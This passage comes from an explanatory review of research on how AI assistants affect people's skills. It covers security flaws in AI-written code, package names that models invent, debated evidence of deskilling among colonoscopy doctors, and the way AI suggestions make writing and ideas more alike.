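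Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, asked 44 professional developers to do one task with GitHub's assistant Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without it. On the harder task, 91% of the developers using Copilot produced working code, compared with 45% of those without it. No solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the easier task, for example, which was to open an encrypted connection, nobody added a check that the security certificate belonged to the right server.

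The developers did no better alone, so this is not the automation bias that Perry and colleagues seem to have found. Copilot and the developers made the same mistake, perhaps because models learn from code that people wrote. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes an experiment that recreated situations in which human programmers had introduced flaws. Copilot repeated the flaw more often than it wrote the corrected version, though less consistently than a human would. A shared mistake can still harm a learner, because the assistant confirms an error that a knowledgeable colleague might have caught.

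### The flaws in current models' code

Models have improved greatly since Codex and now usually write working code, but the security of that code has improved less. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six leading coding agents 450 tasks built from 150 real security flaws. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Five of the six agents produced working code on about 90% of tasks, but the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%, so roughly seven in ten of its working solutions failed the security tests.

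Ordinary code is probably much safer than the code in this study, because Wu and colleagues chose places where somebody had already made a serious mistake, and favoured the harder cases. The flaws also followed a pattern, which is more useful for a learner to know. The agents avoided memory errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, in 34% of the relevant attempts, but avoided revealing private information in fewer than 1%. Wu and colleagues suggest that checking memory is part of writing a function well, whereas deciding which data to withhold requires thinking about who will use the program.

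Learners could pick up both sides of this pattern. A beginner who reads a lot of AI-written code will see many good checks on memory and file names, and may adopt them. They will rarely see code that withholds private data unless someone has asked for it, and could conclude that good code does not need to. This omission is hard to notice. In one of the tasks, an agent built a file importer that passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. A beginner who ran only the functional tests could reasonably have treated the importer as a model answer.

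Agents also copy flaws from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) made existing code in real projects either more or less secure, then had agents fill gaps in the same projects that called for similar code. The share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower when the existing code was insecure. In a simpler setting, where agents built new web applications next to unrelated ones, insecure code in the unrelated applications lowered the share by only about 3 points. A flaw that one trainee accepts could therefore become an example for the agent that helps the next trainee.

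### The same invented name for many users

Assistants sometimes tell programmers to install a package (a bundle of code that anyone can download by name) that does not exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist.

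The invented names often recurred. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced a false name and ran each one ten more times. According to the software-security company Socket, 43% of the false names came back every time. Two students who ask the same question on different days may therefore get the same false answer and independently make the same error.

Models from different companies also invent some of the same package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the 2024 study's questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named were invented, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models. Such overlap is the exception, since 81% of the distinct invented names in the 2024 study each came from only one model. But it means that asking a second company's assistant will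 not always expose the mistake.

A false package name is still unlikely to mislead a learner for long, because the installation normally fails within seconds. Most security flaws cause no such failure, and the learner may even conclude that the code is good because the program works.

### Better models and automatic checks

The evidence is mixed on whether these faults will disappear as models improve. The security company Veracode, which has a commercial interest in the subject, reports in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* that the average security pass rate across more than 100 models has stayed at 56% over four years. That average includes many weak models, and the best model in the latest round, GPT-5.5, had a pass rate of 68%. For package names, the best model Churilov tested in 2026 did no better than the best one in 2024, but the worst models now do far better. Churilov did not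 test the strongest models available and ran one of the five with minimal reasoning to save money, so Churilov's error rates may be too high for the assistants that many programmers now use.

The case for automatic checking is stronger. Wu and colleagues repeated their tasks with one added sentence asking for code that was secure as well as functional. The share of working, secure solutions rose by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of the four models, reaching 46% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but hardly rose for the fourth. A second model could also catch some of the first one's flaws, because different models made different mistakes. For 44% of the original tasks, at least one of the six agents produced a secure solution, compared with 25% for the best single agent, though none did so for the other 56%.

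Models can also often find flaws in their own work. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review flawed code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 70% of cases. Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot to improve developers' finished code following security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption settings but only 42% of the missing checks on the server's certificate, and it did not mention several flaws in the harder task. Only two of the 44 developers had deliberately raised security with Copilot, although all knew the researchers would assess the security of their code. A company would therefore do better to run such a review automatically than to rely on beginners to ask for one.

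Invented packages should be easier to eliminate, because software can check each name against a list of real ones. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes a monitor that does this as the model writes, with the aim of removing all false names. Having the model look up relevant information before it answers is less effective. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which included some very small models, found that this cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. A real package can still be the wrong one, so programmers still need to judge whether it suits their task.

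When a second model silently repairs errors, the beginner has fewer bad examples to copy but gets no practice at spotting them. Caddy's supervisor-checked answers have the same drawback. Showing the beginner what changed and why might provide that practice too, though none of these studies tested that.

### Whether programmers repeat the faults alone

No published study appears to have tested whether programmers keep making an assistant's mistakes after they stop using it. *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (2026) draws on earlier research to warn that novices may accept AI-written code without understanding it and form new misconceptions. But a novice can also form a misconception by misreading correct code, which would not be bias transmission.

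Shen and Tamkin's trial does not show whether programmers repeat an assistant's errors once they work without it. It tested people unaided, but the assistant could give correct answers, so low scores show that people failed to learn something, not that they learned something false. Perry and colleagues studied an assistant that often gave insecure advice, but they did not test its users without it afterwards. Mousavi and colleagues came closest, by accident, because half of their developers used Copilot first and then worked alone. However, the second task involved a different tool, so developers had little opportunity to repeat a specific bad habit they had picked up from Copilot.

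An experiment could easily test whether beginners keep an assistant's habits when they code alone. Researchers could give one group an assistant that always builds database commands in the unsafe way, and another group one that always builds them safely. Both groups would then write new database code without help, some of it in another programming language to test whether the habits carry over. Comparing the groups would also show whether good habits last as well as bad ones. Both kinds of code pass an ordinary test of whether the program works, so the beginners would get no hint about which habit they had learned.

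## Experienced endoscopists working without their AI

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial were learning a library they had never used, but the best-known evidence for deskilling comes from experienced doctors who perform colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel. The doctor, called an endoscopist, guides a flexible camera to the far end of the bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back out, mainly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

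Even good doctors miss some adenomas. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of them. Some never come into the camera's view, and others appear on the screen but the doctor does not recognise them. AI can help doctors recognise adenomas by analysing the video live and drawing a box around anything that looks like a growth. The doctor still steers the camera and decides whether the box is right. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not.

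### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with AI-free colonoscopies from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

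Before the endoscopists started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed it. The detection rate rose for only four of the 19 endoscopists.

Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) per patient as before, and found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist whom UCSF CODEX interviewed for *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, finds this reassuring and explains that cancers and large growths are easier to see. But 14 cancers are too few to draw much of a conclusion from, and the margin of error for advanced adenomas was about half the original rate, so the study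 could have missed a serious decline.

### Other explanations for the fall

Once the centres had the AI, the days on which they used it were chosen at random, but the before-and-after comparison had no random assignment and no control group. If similar centres that never received AI also found fewer adenomas that winter, that would point to a cause other than AI, but the study included no such centres.

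During the same months, on January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the centres gave the freed appointments to other patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* suggests that doctors may have paid less attention to each patient because they were doing about twice as many colonoscopies. But the study did not count screening patients, and the extra patients partly replaced them, so the doctors may have been no busier than before.

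A change in the patients seems a more serious possibility, since people from a waiting list may have had less urgent problems and fewer adenomas. The later patients were slightly younger, but more of them were men, who tend to have more adenomas. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou also criticises the paper for not describing in detail how patients entered the study. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies to the earlier period, which looks more like a target of 200 each than a complete count. If it was a target, the apparent jump in the number of colonoscopies may partly result from how the researchers collected the records.

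The results from days with AI also fit a change in patients. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, which is less than the 28.4% they had managed before they had any help. Suppose that the doctors were as good as ever but about a fifth fewer of the new patients had adenomas. Detection without AI would then fall to about 22.4%. In an earlier trial the same device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, so detection with AI would be about

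22.4% × 1.2 ≈ 26.9%

which is close to the actual 25.3%. Doctors who had become less careful on all days, with or without AI, could have produced the same figures. The figures therefore cannot decide between the two explanations, but they show that the doctors' skill need not have changed at all.

The size of the fall also varied a great deal between centres, as the published counts show.

| Centre | Detection before AI | Detection after, on days without AI | Change in points |
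|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Siddique concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk of deskilling. But Centre 3 may have fallen so far partly because its earlier results were lucky, as with Alibaba's top-rated agents, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Luck does not easily explain why all four centres fell, since those with a poor first three months should have improved.

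Five of the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the overall decline, weighted by number of patients. These five were the women in the study, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. With so few doctors involved, a bad winter for one or two of them could have changed the result considerably. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which is the most direct sign of whether they were looking less carefully.

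Some critics accept the fall but doubt that it is harmful. In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to other parts, such as making sure the camera sees the whole lining. If that happened in Poland, other parts of the doctors' work should have improved. The study recorded no such improvement, but it did not measure how much of the lining the doctors inspected. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

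### Longer and later studies

Doctors at a Japanese hospital showed no such decline over three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors also worked both with and without it. The study covered 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The researchers paired 2,356 patients from the AI rooms with 2,356 similar patients from the other rooms. They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when doctors do better than a set standard and falls when they do worse. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, and those who started lower showed no significant change.

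An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called this "a reassuring signal" but noted that the study covered a single centre, left out beginners and had developers of the AI on its team. The editorial also wrongly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were highly experienced. More importantly, doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and ordinary improvement could have hidden a small loss from using AI.

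In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East pointed out that, in the Japanese data, doctors found more invasive cancers and high-grade adenomas without AI. They suggested that the AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across. Doctors would be unlikely to overlook such large growths, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching had not accounted for.

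The team's reply is convincing, and its counts weaken the objection further. In groups of equal size, there were nearly as many high-grade adenomas with AI (72) as without it (79). The reported rates of 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it seem to be shares of all the growths found, and the AI group's share is lower partly because doctors found more small growths with AI. The gap in cancers (31 against 16) is harder to dismiss. If it reflects a difference between the patients, the groups were less well matched than they appeared.

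The most useful follow-up came from Norway in June 2026 and shares a researcher, Mori, with the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were relatively inexperienced, having previously done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The study counted how often doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, whether or not it was an adenoma.

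| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Their later rate of 36.3% mostly reflects which of them did the colonoscopies, rather than a lasting benefit. The three doctors with the highest initial rates did 41% of the group's colonoscopies in the first phase and 71% in the last. After adjusting for differences between doctors and patients, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change in the group's rate between those phases. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly in any phase.

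This is evidence against a large and lasting loss, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The study also left out growths smaller than 5 mm, which a less careful doctor would be most likely to miss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline among the Polish doctors may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor who expects the AI's box to appear on some days may search less actively on the others, and may recover after a few weeks without AI. That would explain why the two studies differ, but the Japanese doctors, who also moved between rooms with and without AI, showed no decline.

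Trainees might be more vulnerable, because they learn to search while the AI is already drawing boxes. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools randomized trials of their performance with the AI on. Orzeszko and colleagues instead compared the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training by each of three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. The AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully.

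That is the opposite of what never-skilling would predict, but six doctors are too few to settle the matter. The 6,000 patients make each doctor's rate precise without showing why the doctors differ. If trainees' detection rates typically vary by about 5 points for reasons unrelated to AI, the difference between two groups of three has a standard error of

5 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 4 percentage points

Three slightly better doctors in one group could easily produce the observed 5-point gap. Trainees' rates ranged from 14% to 36% in earlier research, so variation of this size seems realistic.

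*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Deskilling in colonoscopy remains possible, but the Norwegian and Japanese results make a permanent loss of six points look unlikely.

### Less vigilance, or the machine's own misses

If the Polish decline was real, the doctors probably became less vigilant, since someone with 28 years of experience is unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. In another letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the AI was on. They infer that doctors wait for the AI's box instead of searching the whole picture. The experiment did not test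 whether doctors keep looking at the screen that way when they later work without AI.

Lower vigilance differs from the bias transmission that Vicente and colleagues found, in which students made the AI's particular mistake and almost no others. An endoscopist who had learned an AI's blind spot would miss the kinds of growth that the AI misses but still find the rest. The detection rate cannot show this pattern, because it measures only whether a doctor found any adenoma.

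The Polish study was also poorly suited to detecting a learned blind spot, because its detection rate excluded sessile serrated lesions. These are flat growths that can also become cancer and are easy to confuse with normal lining. Levartovsky and Kopylov are concerned that AI helps less with these lesions than with adenomas, so it makes sense to look for a learned blind spot there. The little evidence available points against one. In Orzeszko and colleagues' study, the doctors who had trained with AI found such lesions in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1% for the other doctors.

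A proper test would compare the growths that doctors miss with those that the AI misses. Researchers could record colonoscopies done without AI, both before and after the doctors had used it. A panel of experts could mark every growth visible in the videos, and the researchers could run the AI on the same videos. If the doctors became more likely to miss the growths that the AI also missed, but no more likely to miss the others, they would have picked up its errors. If they missed more of both kinds, reduced vigilance would be the better explanation.

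### Which skills doctors can afford to lose

Some doctors question whether this kind of skill loss matters. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told The New York Times that the big question would be "So what? Is that important?" In AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, he gives map reading as an example of a skill that people have handed over to technology without harm. But he also says that doctors need to stay sharp because AI tools are not always available. Whether losing a skill is harmless therefore depends on how often doctors have to work without the tool.

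A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that AI adds 8 percentage points to detection when it is on, as in the randomized trials, and costs 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. If a is the share of colonoscopies that doctors do without AI, the gain and the loss cancel out when

8(1 − a) = 6a, so a = 8 / 14 ≈ 57%

On these figures, patients as a whole would benefit unless the AI was off more than half the time. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerate the gain, because the doctors in them may have become less vigilant on their days without AI. Zhou replies that finding out would require checking each trial's design. In the Polish centres, detection with AI was no better than it had been before the AI arrived. If that was because the doctors had changed, rather than the patients, the doctors' decline cancelled out the AI's benefit even when it was working.

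Opening the abdomen is a surgical skill that has become less necessary. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon whom Tanner (2026) quotes in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, once worried that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to do it when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. But while the newer techniques were improving, patients still needed surgeons with the old skill.

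Colonoscopy AI has not reached that point. It can mark only what the camera shows, and doctors need to recognise growths themselves to notice when it has missed one. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore consider a shift in skills safe only if hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading, for instance through regular practice without it. The comparison with map reading understates the risk, because a driver soon notices when the navigation has gone wrong, while an endoscopist who misses an adenoma may learn of it only years later, when the patient returns with cancer.

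## Writing and ideas that grow more alike

Homogenization can happen without anyone making a mistake, and it shows only when someone compares many people's work. By contrast, an endoscopist who misses an adenoma has made a mistake regardless of what other doctors do. Homogenization and error overlap when the shared content is wrong, as it was for the medical students who all picked the same false option.

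### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

The software company's support agents in the Philippines shifted towards American English, but they were writing for American customers. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) looked for a similar shift in people writing about their own lives. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had always lived in the country where they were born. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

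The researchers randomly assigned people to write with or without AI. Thirty-six of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw grey suggestions from GPT-4o after the cursor, each up to ten words long, and could accept one by pressing a key. The researchers did not ask the model for American content, but the first food it suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

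Indian writers accepted an average of 25% of the suggestions in each task, and Americans accepted 19%. AI text made up about 53% of the Indians' finished texts and 42% of the Americans'.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average text similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a computer model could tell the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
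| How often it could tell the writer's country, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indian writers who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |
| Indian writers who chose Christmas | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Indian writers who chose sushi | 0% | 8% |

The emails are the most informative result, because they contain no festivals or dishes that would reveal the writer's country. When people wrote with AI, the computer model identified their country little better than it would have by always guessing "Indian", which was right for 36 of the 65 emails (55%). The suggestions must have changed how people phrased an ordinary request. Corrected grammar is unlikely to be the main reason, since the AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

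Texts also became more alike within each country, so some of the convergence had nothing to do with culture. To measure how far each country's writing had moved toward the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared each country's AI-assisted texts with the other country's unassisted ones. The AI brought Indian writing closer to unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and they are less certain than the published tests suggest, because those tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote the texts.

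The change is visible in descriptions of the Hindu festival Diwali. One person writing alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps, honouring cows and setting off firecrackers. Someone using AI wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", new clothes, gifts, and a time of happiness and warmth. Another person writing alone, about the rice dish biryani, described the Malabar style, which uses nutmeg, and listed the pickle and chutney that go with it, while a writer using AI praised its "rich flavors" and aromatic rice. Agarwal and colleagues see this as Indians describing their own culture from a Western point of view.

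The examples are less clear-cut than that. The AI-assisted Diwali text also mentions lamps, fireworks and cleaning the house to welcome prosperity, and the biryani text names the Hyderabadi variety. Different people wrote the paired texts, so some of the contrast may come from the writers. The evidence that the AI changed people's choices is even weaker. If three of the 60 Indian writers would have chosen sushi anyway, all three would have been in the AI group by chance about one time in five.

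An AI assistant may influence a text without the writer noticing. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people, showing them replays of their writing sessions, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before people had worked out what they wanted to say, so they judged the suggestion and built on it instead of looking for an idea of their own. Topics that the AI raised were more likely to appear in the finished text, even after the researchers accounted for the words people had accepted directly. The writers still felt fully in control because they could always edit. The assistant in this study was set up to argue one side of a question, so an ordinary one may influence people less.

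### Better stories that resemble each other

An assistant can improve every writer's work and still leave the group with less variety. The best-known demonstration is Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). According to MIT Sloan ME's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, participants wrote eight-sentence stories, and some could get up to five three-sentence story ideas from an AI. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable. The least creative writers gained most, much as the least skilled support agents did. But the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to each other.

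These results are compatible because quality belongs to each story and variety belongs to the set. Whether the loss matters depends on what the stories are for. A teacher who wants every student to write competently may be happy with the trade. A publisher who needs one outstanding story may not be. Suppose ten people each propose an idea, and the ideas' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The best of the ten will score about

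5 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 8.1

If an assistant raises the average to 6 but halves the spread, the best will score about

6 + 1.54 × 1 ≈ 7.5

With these invented numbers, the typical idea is better but the best one is worse. Ideas can differ in content without differing in quality, so the size of any real loss depends on how good the missing ideas would have been.

*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) suggests that people have good ideas in areas that AI answers rarely cover. Human ideas that widened the range also tended to be more creative, but this link was weaker or reversed for AI ideas. The same gaps appeared across 66 models, and people working with an AI did not fill them.

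*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled several earlier studies of GPT-3 and GPT-4 and found that the models' ideas were more alike than people's in every comparison. The difference ranged from small (0.38 standard deviations) to very large (5.5). But a model's unedited list of ideas is a poor guide to what people submit.

In newer experiments, people's own editing restores much of the variety. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, had 200 people write a short story and 400 write a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could chat freely with an assistant running on GPT-5 mini, and most of those asked it for at least one complete draft. The assistant's drafts were very alike, and its stories often opened with "I woke up". Few people submitted a draft unchanged. The final texts from people who had the assistant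 were much closer in variety to those from people who wrote alone, though still more alike on most measures.

The researchers also paid half of the participants bonuses for originality and the other half for technical quality. Among people with AI, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches. Their stories also tended to be more varied, but that difference could have been due to chance. They still used the assistant but kept less of its text word for word, and their writing scored slightly lower on technical quality. Students and new employees are usually rewarded for technical quality rather than originality, since a grade or a supervisor's approval depends on meeting a standard.

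Jo and Raghavan found that people who knew AI tools better relied more on the suggestions and wrote more similar texts. They did not assign experience at random, so experienced users may be people who care less about sounding different.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) split story writing into planning, writing, reviewing and revising, and gave one stage to a person and the rest to an AI. Changing which stage the person handled improved either creativity or variety at the expense of the other.

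### How alike the answers of different models are

Different models often give similar answers, so a class or an office may not keep its variety by using several of them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model and measured how similar the texts were. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's model Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

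For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison makes the models look more uniform than they are, because any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. A metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief express different ideas, but both are short English sentences about time.

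Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that addressed the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models seem to repeat themselves, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

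The critique also corrects the most famous example. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors for time from 25 models fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving. In their own sample of 15 newer models, 81% used the river. The answers still show little variety, but other metaphors do turn up occasionally, so a user might get more of them by asking differently.

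Neither team knows how often people would choose the river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by collecting answers from people online, but they suspected that most came from an AI and left them out. Researchers may find it increasingly hard to measure what human writing would look like without AI.

Answers from different companies' models have become more alike over time. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the Alternate Uses Task, in which a model lists unusual uses for an everyday object such as a shoe, the average similarity between different companies' answers rose from about 0.50 among the earliest models to more than 0.60 among the latest. On the requests that Jiang and colleagues had used, it rose less, from about 0.66 to just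 under 0.68.

The second pair of figures is lower than the 0.71 to 0.82 for the same requests in the earlier study, probably because the two teams used different embedding models. Scores are therefore comparable only within a study. Patel and colleagues also treated each list of uses as a single text and did not adjust for length or layout. If newer models now all format lists the same way, their similarity would rise even if their ideas stayed as varied as before. The rise also does not show that any single model has become less creative, since two very original lists can resemble each other.

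### Ideas that stay similar without the AI

As with the support agents, showing that people have learned to think or write alike requires testing them without AI. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran the longest such test in *When ChatGPT is gone*. They randomly assigned 61 university students to work alone or with ChatGPT on two creative tasks a day, the Alternate Uses Task and a product-design problem. Everyone worked alone on day 1, one group worked with ChatGPT for the next five days, and everyone worked alone again on days 7 and 30.

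On the Alternate Uses Task, the two groups' answers were equally varied at the start. While one group had ChatGPT, its answers had an average similarity of about 0.51, compared with 0.37 for students working alone. The scores were 0.36 and 0.33 on day 7, and 0.39 and 0.33 on day 30. Liu and colleagues conclude that the boost to creativity disappeared once students no longer had ChatGPT, but their answers remained more alike.

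Both halves of that conclusion need some caution. In the detailed results, former ChatGPT users did better when working alone in two tests, for the usefulness of their product ideas on day 7 and for novelty on day 30. The novelty result conflicts with the text, which reports no difference.

The evidence that the sameness lasted comes from about 30 students in each group and, on day 30, from a single object, a sponge. The gap between the groups was twice as large on day 30 as on day 7, although a fading habit should have made it smaller. Chance, differences between the objects, or continued use of ChatGPT could explain the increase. The students had more than three weeks to use ChatGPT on their own, and those who had practised with it for five days may have done so more often. If so, the experiment would still have caused the sameness, but by starting a new routine rather than through anything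 the students retained from the five days.

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), Kumar, Jordan and colleagues tested more people after a much shorter delay. Their 460 participants did the Alternate Uses Task for three objects. One group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, another saw seven general strategies for finding ideas, and a third group worked alone. After playing the video game Snake for a minute, everyone worked alone on a new object.

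For the new object, each person who had seen strategies came up with ideas that were less original and more like one another than those of people who had never had help. Kumar and colleagues report that ideas from different people in this group were also more alike. The group that had seen ready-made ideas showed no lasting loss of variety or originality.

A list of strategies need not do less harm than a list of answers, because a strategy is easier to carry over to a new problem. An unusual use for a shoe is little help in thinking of uses for a tyre, but advice to combine the object with something else applies to both. Students in the tissue experiment likewise applied the AI's rule to samples the AI had never labelled.

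The experiment cannot show that the AI was essential to the convergence, because no group received a similar list of strategies from a human teacher. GPT-4o based its strategies on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist that people devised, and a class that learned the checklist from a textbook might have converged just as much.

### Chatbot words in human speech

Word choice is easier to trace than ideas, because chatbots use certain words especially often. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) combines an experiment on individuals with an analysis of podcasts.

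In one experiment, 496 native English speakers played a game in which they identified pictures from a chatbot's descriptions. For each pair of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", the chatbot consistently used one, chosen at random. When people described the pictures aloud, they used a word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 17% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and the figures were 58% and 23%.

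The gap shrank from 44 to 35 percentage points, so about four-fifths of the effect remained, a share within the range for learned errors in the tissue experiments. Only 3% of people had noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's vocabulary. Because people were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the chatbot's words caused the change, but the evidence covers only minutes. People also pick up words from human partners, and Yakura and colleagues describe the effect as similar in size to what earlier studies found in human conversations.

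Yakura and colleagues transcribed about 931,000 podcast episodes spanning several years and kept the roughly 825,000 that sounded unscripted. To estimate how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they built a comparison series from how often speakers used words that ChatGPT does not favour, combined so that the series matched the trend in "delve" before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than the series predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Its use did not rise in sports podcasts.

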